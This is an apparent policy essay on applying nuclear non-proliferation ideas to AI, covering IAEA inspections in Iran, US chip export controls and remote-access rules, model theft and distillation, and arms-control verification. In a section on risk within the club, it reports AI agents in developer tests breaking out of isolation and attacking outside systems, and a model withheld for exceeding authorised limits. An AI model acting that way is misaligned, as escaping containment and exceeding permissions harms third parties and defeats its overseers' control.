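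*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in November 2026, and that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran had also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025 but never let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the enriched uranium remain at one site, but it cannot check. The agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Safeguards can no longer show that Iran isn't building a bomb, though this does not mean that it is.

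Iran's foreign ministry blames the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks may explain why Iran closed the sites, but they cannot explain the finding of 12 June, which came before the bombing. The Western powers reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but they also harmed the non-proliferation regime by ending the arrangement through which outsiders knew where the uranium was.

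In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that Russia, China and Niger voted against. Ali Vaez, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, called the move "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto sanctions (AFP, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). The procedure was the same as in 2006, but the great powers were less willing to act together on the IAEA's findings.

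Iran can legally leave the NPT on three months' notice. Members of its parliament have registered withdrawal bills, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, but in late November 2026 its foreign ministry still described Iran as bound by the treaty. The Kremlin does not want Iran to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Apparently, Russia will protect Iran from punishment but would still prefer that it remain without nuclear weapons.

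### Fewer nuclear powers than people expected

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, five of which the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first device in 2006, and no new nuclear power has appeared since.

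This is a much better record than Kennedy feared, but his warning is a poor measure of what would have happened without the treaty, because many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one.

The treaty's diplomacy is in worse condition. Its parties hold a review conference roughly every five years, and the one that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the last draft stated that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had taken out an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons was also removed, apparently because Russia objected.

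The five nuclear-weapon states did cooperate in methodically removing specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both this resistance and the Iran war for the conference's failure. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

His alarm is understandable, but a failed conference leaves every party's legal obligations in place. Bandarra (2026) notes in *No Consensus, Again* that the NPT remains among the most widely accepted security treaties after 16 years of deadlock. The number of nuclear-armed states did not grow during those years. The failed conferences are better evidence that countries without nuclear weapons are losing patience with the nuclear-armed states than that they are about to build their own weapons.

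### What explains the restraint

Scholars disagree about why so few states built the bomb. R. Scott Kemp disputes the most obvious explanation, that suppliers denied them the means. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that many countries, including some developing ones, can build simple centrifuges for enriching uranium without foreign help. If so, export controls cannot account for most of the restraint, though they still seem to have had a small effect. Iran obtained centrifuge designs through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which suggests that foreign help saved it time.

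In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), Francis Gavin argued that the United States worked to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War and after it, protecting countries that abstained and threatening those that did not. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw on this work to rank non-proliferation alongside European reconstruction and the Cold War balance of power among American priorities. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave the Soviet Union a larger role in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argued that the two superpowers, despite their rivalry, colluded to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons because both benefited from keeping the number of nuclear powers small.

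Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), emphasised how the treaty changed what governments wanted. As more states joined, governments came to see a nuclear weapon less as a mark of national greatness and more as a breach of decent conduct. Sweden's history partly supports her case, since the country gave up its plans for a bomb in the 1960s without a formal alliance to protect it.

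The explanations are hard to separate because several often apply to the same country. Japan had an American guarantee, faced American pressure, accepted inspections and had strong domestic opposition to the bomb. But the explanations have different practical implications. Another regime could copy export controls fairly easily, while security guarantees are expensive and a norm can take decades to form. Collusion needs great powers that have a common interest and enough influence over their friends. Emery-Xu and colleagues suspect such powers will be harder to find in a world with several competing powers. The evidence from Iran best fits the explanations that stress great-power policy, since sanctions and inspection achieved most while those powers agreed.

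### When non-proliferation is enough

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the case for a non-proliferation regime for AI depends on three questions, none of which they think anyone can yet answer. One is whether outsiders can benefit from a technology without receiving it or its dangerous inputs. Nuclear power partly meets this condition. Iran's Bushehr plant runs on Russian fuel, so Iran can get electricity from it without enriching uranium. But a country that insists on making its own fuel needs centrifuges, which can also produce material for a bomb. An AI developer could let foreigners use a model without giving them its weights. But if dangerous AI needed only the chips that ordinary economies depend on, denying outsiders those chips would be difficult or impossible.

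If the technology can cause mass destruction and no defence exists, each new holder adds to the danger, particularly if small groups could use it. If denial is incomplete, a state with some computing power, but less than its rivals, may also respond to a serious threat by neglecting safety to catch up.

The remaining question is whether the incentive to take risks levels off within the club, as it did for nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, another warhead added little, and the two could agree to cap their arsenals. Keeping the club small helped, because more nuclear-armed opponents would have given them a reason to want more warheads.

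An invented example shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose each holder of a technology has a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe in the first year, and that the risks are independent. If the risk then halves every year, a club of three has about a 6 per cent chance of ever causing a catastrophe, compared with 33 per cent for twenty holders, so non-proliferation removes most of the danger. If the risk instead stays at 1 per cent a year, the club of three has a 78 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within fifty years, and twenty holders would be almost certain to cause one. In that case, keeping others out only delays catastrophe, and safety depends on whether the club's members will accept limits on themselves.

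## Non-proliferation applied to AI

By late 2026 the United States had some version of each part of NPT+ for AI. It restricted exports of advanced chips, it had an oral understanding with China about military use, and its companies let foreigners use their models over the internet. These measures don't form a regime, mainly because American policy is inconsistent about China. Emery-Xu and colleagues imagined both countries inside the club, so that neither would have to limit the other's computing infrastructure. The United States treats China as a fellow member in the understanding on military use, but as the most important outsider in its chip controls.

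### Denial

The US chip export controls are regulations that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued since October 2022. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly attribute them to "the recent Chips Act". The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 mainly subsidises chip factories and research in the United States. The difference matters because an administration can rewrite a regulation without a vote in Congress.

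The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the controls have expanded gradually but unevenly since 2022. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it until November 2026.

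In the meantime it relaxed the controls on China. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip that is now two generations behind the company's best. BIS had previously refused such exports by default, but from January 2026 it considered them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions. For example, exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips that Nvidia shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips bound for China.

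In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that chip exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). One obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. It allowed the first deliveries in August, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold China 2.4 billion dollars' worth of H200s and related chips in a single quarter. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason, and that Jensen Huang, its chief executive and the most vocal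 advocate of the sales, had left the week before.

It is unclear how many H200s China has. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Even if the whole $2.4 billion had paid for those chips, they would have cost only $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia sold many of them in other quarters, or they came through other channels, or the figure is wrong.

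The argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps China dependent on American suppliers. Huang had argued that shutting American companies out would help their Chinese competitors, and a unilateral regime lasts only as long as others need the supplier. But the chips also give China the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it, and Beijing's import limits suggest that it does not intend to become dependent anyway. Trump acknowledged the dilemma on 20 November. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but added that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

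The American government has also been divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured chip sales, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules in November, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, though agencies rarely attribute their own rules to others. Pressure from exporters also weakened the Cold War controls, but mostly after the threat had receded, whereas the pressure over AI chips came while officials still described the threat as growing.

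### Partners

The United States has also tried to turn its unilateral controls into a joint effort. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure technology supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. In November 2026 the six countries signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster, the signatories agreed to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. They also promised to protect the ports, energy supplies and computer networks on which the supply chain relies.

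The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, are missing from the list. Both governments already restrict some exports under their own laws, but without them the declaration leaves out the two narrowest points in the supply chain. At least as VOA describes it, the declaration also has no common list of controlled goods like those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group or Wassenaar.

Signing the declaration did not exempt partners from American export controls. The State Department announced the declaration on 15 November. The same weekend, BIS released its new rule, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore because of the risk that someone there will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for certain preapproved companies, and that Israeli chip designers may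 face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval. If partners face much the same restrictions as outsiders, they have less reason to police smuggling for Washington.

China objected to the declaration. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups. States outside the nuclear club have long made the same complaint, but China is far better able than most of them to build its own supply chain.

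### Norms of use

Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement, one that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the second would allow the drone to choose for itself once a person had ordered the operation.

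No written statement shows which version the leaders meant. VOA found no mention of the agreement in any document released after the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", but it does not mention armed forces. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a much narrower commitment in a published statement, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

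Neither government has published a military doctrine that would put the Shenzhen understanding into practice. Even a clear rule might achieve little if the human has only seconds to decide and simply approves what the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to act faster than its adversaries, and warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

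### Compensation

The benefits of AI are unusually easy to share without sharing the technology. A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. A hospital in Kenya could use the model to read scans without holding a copy. The developer can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who make them. Russia's supply of fuel to Iran's Bushehr power station is a similar arrangement, because the plant can run without Iran enriching uranium for it.

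The arrangement also makes the customer dependent. A supplier that can cut off terrorists could also cut off a government during a trade dispute, and it may be able to read what its customers send. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Stafford and Trager (2022), who found that formal guarantees to share the benefits can persuade some weaker states to drop out of a race. No such guarantee exists for AI. Foreigners have access because American companies want to sell it to them, and they would have reason to doubt a promise based only on that commercial interest.

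A country that doubts the promise of access can download a Chinese open-weight model, adapt it and run it on local machines for as long as it likes. As such models improve, an offer of access becomes a weaker incentive. Denial and compensation therefore interfere with each other in a way they did not for nuclear power, because suppliers did not give reactors away.

### How chips get past the controls

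A company that cannot buy restricted chips legally can smuggle them, rent them abroad or buy substitutes made at home.

Evidence that a Chinese company used restricted chips does not necessarily show that it smuggled them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of leading Chinese open-weight models that found numerical patterns in the weights suggesting they were trained on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot export to China. American officials had already accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of using such chips. But training on Blackwells rented in Malaysia would presumably leave the same patterns as training on Blackwells smuggled to Shanghai. If the finding is right, the controls failed to prevent access, but the patterns do not show how. Chips that could prove their own location would help investigators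 tell the difference.

Chinese customers could easily rent computing time on advanced chips abroad until late 2026. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold Chinese customers time on them. BIS had also advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the seller shipped nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served the Chinese market.

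*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reverses this approach. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. If a data centre refuses to give the exporter enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Chip exports to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

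The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that during training. By a rough calculation, 750 chips would then need nearly thirteen months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount of training above which the European AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The threshold is therefore well below what a company would need to train a leading model quickly.

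BIS adds together data centres that work as a unified whole, so an operator cannot simply split its chips between two linked buildings. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but adequate for running many copies of a finished model.

The bureau also exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users. The exemption protects ordinary business, but applying it requires knowing how the chips are used, because a customer could train a language model on the same hardware.

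The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress has not passed such a law. Even so, Chinese companies took the rule seriously. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that rented chips had been important to Chinese companies.

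Domestic production is slower but would be more permanent. Bessent believes that China is "probably many years behind" in chips, and the slow progress on EUV machines supports his view. Chinese designers could once hope to avoid that bottleneck by having advanced chips made abroad, but the November rule narrows this option too. A company with enough electricity and money can compensate for inferior chips by using more of them. In that case, the controls make computing power more expensive but don't prevent its use.

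### How models get past the controls

An outsider who obtains a finished model, most simply by stealing it, does not need the chips that trained it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte and fit on a portable disk. Nobody can establish from outside how many copies of a file exist, whereas inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium.

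Governments have done less to control model weights than chips. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but BIS removed that control in November 2026 along with most of the rest of the rule. The control would have given the government a say when a company wanted to move its weights abroad, though it would not have stopped theft. Protection now depends mainly on developers' security and on whatever the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration do about theft.

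Distillation lets an outsider copy much of a strong model's skill without a break-in. The outsider sends the model a great many questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. The second model will not be identical, but it can cost much less to train than the original. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models in this way. A developer can limit requests, hide the model's intermediate reasoning or close suspicious accounts. But it can't easily tell a competitor from an ordinary business with many questions, and a competitor can open many accounts. The interface offered to outsiders as compensation therefore also gives them a way to copy the technology.

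The largest leak is the deliberate publication of model weights. Anyone can copy published weights, remove the safeguards through further training and keep the result, and no later agreement can recall the copies. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by only about three months on average. The practical gap may have been larger, because the estimate used an index of many benchmarks and developers sometimes tune their models to do well on benchmarks. The average lag is also a poor guide to any particular danger, since a model could be a few months behind on average and much further behind in, say, finding flaws in software.

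Publication is a much bigger problem for an AI club than theft. The United States and China have made no promise about AI comparable to the one the NPT requires of nuclear-weapon states, and companies in both countries have published weights. Chinese developers gain customers and influence by doing so, especially while American rules deny them the chips to serve foreign customers on a large scale. China would probably want something in return for stopping, most obviously chips.

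### How long an advantage in compute lasts

Even a perfect blockade on chips would only delay outsiders, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Suppose a club can use ten times as much compute as the best-equipped outsider, and the compute needed for any fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years the requirement has fallen by a factor of *r<sup>t</sup>*, so the outsider can match the club's present systems when *r<sup>t</sup>* = 10, or *t* = log 10 / log *r*.

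| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to erode a tenfold advantage | Time to erode a hundredfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the slowest rate. It compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen almost threefold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. A tenfold advantage would last 1.4 years at the fast end of that interval and 3.9 years at the slow end.

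The other two rates are assumptions, but neither is absurd. The sixfold rate applies to an outsider whose computing power doubles in the same year that algorithms improve threefold. The sixteenfold rate allows for gains that the 2024 estimate could not include, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, and for distillation, which lets a follower skip much of the leader's work. The calculation also assumes outsiders learn of better algorithms immediately. The advantage would last longer if the club could keep its methods secret, but algorithms have been hard to keep secret so far.

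A hundredfold advantage lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one, so stricter denial brings diminishing returns. The club can still stay ahead, because its own systems improve while outsiders catch up with the old ones. This lead is useful if the danger comes from falling behind a rival, but much less useful if a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself. A system that could help someone make a pathogen would be just as dangerous if a better system existed elsewhere.

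### The dispute over non-proliferation

The best-known case for non-proliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer). They aim non-proliferation mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors, and rely on deterrence, including threats of sabotage, to restrain rival great powers. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, to protect model weights from theft, and to require safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks. The great powers could cooperate on this despite their rivalry because none of them wants terrorists to be able to use AI as a weapon. The superpowers set an encouraging precedent when they worked together against nuclear proliferation.

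This version avoids the question of whether China belongs in the club, since China would have its own reasons to join. But it fits poorly with American policy, which has concentrated on controlling chips. A terrorist group is unlikely to train a leading model. It would take a published or stolen one and run it on a few rented machines, far below the threshold in the November rule, so controls on weights matter much more against terrorists than controls on chips.

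Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argued against non-proliferation in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She reasons that once a leading developer has achieved a dangerous capability, the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly that governments would need ever more intrusive controls to contain it, and would end up having to police ordinary computers. She recommends treating the interval before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", during which society can build defences such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

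The figures in the table support Toner's premise, but they also show that denial has a role in her plan. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold advantage adds about two years to the buffer. Two years would be enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software. It might not be enough to develop and distribute vaccines against unknown pathogens, and if a weapon has no defence, a buffer only postpones the harm. Toner's argument is therefore strongest where defenders can use the same AI systems to protect themselves, as they often can in cybersecurity.

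In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a nuclear bomb, and that governments should regulate its particular uses. Nuclear controls could focus on a few materials with few other uses, but the chips that train a dangerous model also run search engines and hospital software.

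Defenders can reply that the comparison requires only a scarce physical input that somebody can control, and that AI has one for now. This holds for the development of new systems, but it doesn't address the harm done by denying access to chips, which grows as more of the economy depends on them. Officials have already had to exempt online shops and social media companies. They will face many more such requests, and somebody will have to verify how the chips are used under each exemption.

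### Whether the risk levels off inside the club

Emery-Xu and colleagues thought non-proliferation could be enough if developers learned to build a class of AI systems that reliably did what their makers intended. Members of the club would then have little reason to risk building other kinds of systems for a modest gain in capability, much as the superpowers eventually had little reason to add warheads.

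The leading developers had not reached that point in the summer of 2026. In July, during a test by OpenAI, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's published models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic, another leading American developer, disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during tests it had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency.

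None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and they are too few to show whether the risk is rising. Developers may also find more accidents because they look harder. But the accidents happened at two of the companies that any plausible club would include, so keeping AI from everyone else would not have prevented them. They also undermine the assumption that a member of the club fully controls what it holds, since an AI system, unlike a nuclear warhead, may try to escape.

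The developers' response is mixed evidence about their incentives. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. A company that gives up a release for safety reasons is evidently willing to sacrifice something for caution. But OpenAI resumed the paused training, and shelving one model is different from deciding that existing models are good enough.

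Governments appear even less satisfied. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China can reason the same way about American models. A lead in AI is also profitable, which an additional warhead never was, so companies would have a reason to keep pursuing a lead even if their governments felt secure.

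## What verified limits between great powers require, and their record

If the members of an AI club keep taking serious risks, they will have to limit one another as well as exclude everyone else. Great powers have rarely agreed to such limits, even though two rivals that cut their forces in step could often keep the same balance of power for less money.

### The transparency-security trade-off

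Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see how to defeat the country they are inspecting. They consider fear of cheating an incomplete explanation for the rarity of arms control, since a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

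Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. The monitoring has to meet two requirements:

- *Transparency.* The chance of detection must be high enough to deter secret arming. It has to be higher if a secret programme could succeed quickly, or if the new weapon would greatly change the balance of power.
- *Security.* The monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement.

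These requirements can conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deterring cheating takes a 70 per cent chance of detection, but inspections that achieve more than 60 per cent would expose too many military secrets. The two sides then cannot reach an agreement that relies on these inspections alone. They can agree without inspections if the watching state's satellites can achieve 75 per cent on their own. They can also agree if negotiators redesign the inspections to reveal less, so that inspectors can achieve 80 per cent without exposing too many secrets.

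Coe and Vaynman find historical examples of all three outcomes. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Special Security Office both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could not rule out hidden weapons without examining the office and Saddam's palaces, but the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq mostly obstructed inspections at such sites. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that fuller inspections would have prevented the war. Their claim is harder to establish, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam in any case.

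Inspections can also reveal a country's weakness to its allies. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required. The Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and ministers feared that if inspections revealed this, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

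The superpowers redesigned inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles had mobile launchers and could be hidden from satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and anywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The later American proposal gave inspectors access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

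Better surveillance technology does not always make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools such as small satellites and AI can make monitoring more reliable but also espionage more effective. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret.

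### Why some technologies are easier to limit

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates technologies on two dimensions. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. This rating depends on the technology's physical appearance, whether its military and civilian versions are developed separately, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, judged by its range of uses and the cost of adopting more of it.

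When banned and permitted versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, and this is riskier if the technology is widely used in both military and commercial products. For instance, an inspector checking a drone factory for one banned model might discover weaknesses in other military drones and copy trade secrets from the commercial ones.

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, scoring each as high or low on each dimension. To make sure they had missed none, they searched the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases.

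| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases: space technology until 1970, long-range rockets after 1970. Agreements face the fewest obstacles | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, which rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, either narrow in scope or with intrusive inspections | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

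The bottom right cell is called a "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it because the armed forces and the economy use it for few purposes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft.

By the 1970s, space technology had moved into the dead zone, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what they were for. But a 1970s spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites for many tasks. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle in the list of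 banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle wasn't a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much.

A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and for its missile forces. By 1972 the superpowers had agreed to limit missile launchers in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets, because the armed forces had moved their missiles into underground silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites. The explanations are compatible, because a satellite can count silos only if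 it can see them and they look different from civilian launch pads.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and consider the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Their evidence is weaker for AI than for weapons. They excluded technologies that merely improve other weapons, partly because states gain little from limiting them, but they describe AI as one of these enabling technologies, so they are extrapolating to it from five cases of a different type. They suggest governing how states behave instead of what they possess, but admit that others could then respond only after the damage was done.

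### Time to react

Detection is useful only if somebody can act on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that any proposal for verified limits has to answer five questions:

- How long would it take to discover a violation? A simple ceiling is easier to police than a rule that distinguishes good purposes from bad ones.
- How long is the breakout time, from the start of a violation to a decisive capability?
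- Could other states disrupt the programme within that time, by force if necessary?
- What position would each great power be in if the agreement collapsed? A state will hesitate to sign if collapse would leave it worse off than before.
- How would states get from today's situation to the proposed one?

The answers to the first three have to satisfy a simple condition:

*discovery time + response time < breakout time*

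If it takes six months to discover a violation and another two years to respond effectively, the agreement is safe when breakout takes three years. A violator that can break out in one year still wins, even though the other parties have known about the violation for six months by then.

This condition can be too strict. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring were perfect and posed no security risk, an agreement would be worthwhile even with a very short breakout time. The victim would learn of a violation at once and could start responding the same day. It would then face the same race as it would have without the agreement, but would have saved money in the meantime. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, and find that its main results still hold. But real monitoring is imperfect and carries risks, and the condition matters most when a state has given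 up something it cannot quickly recover, such as a technological lead.

An agreement is difficult to reach because the leading state would have to sacrifice its lead, and its leaders may overestimate how long that lead would otherwise last. President Harry Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had explained why it soon would. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a cap could backfire by holding several competitors just below a dangerous capability, where each would be tempted to cheat. Without the cap, one might have pulled so far ahead that the others gave up.

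### When the threat of retaliation fails

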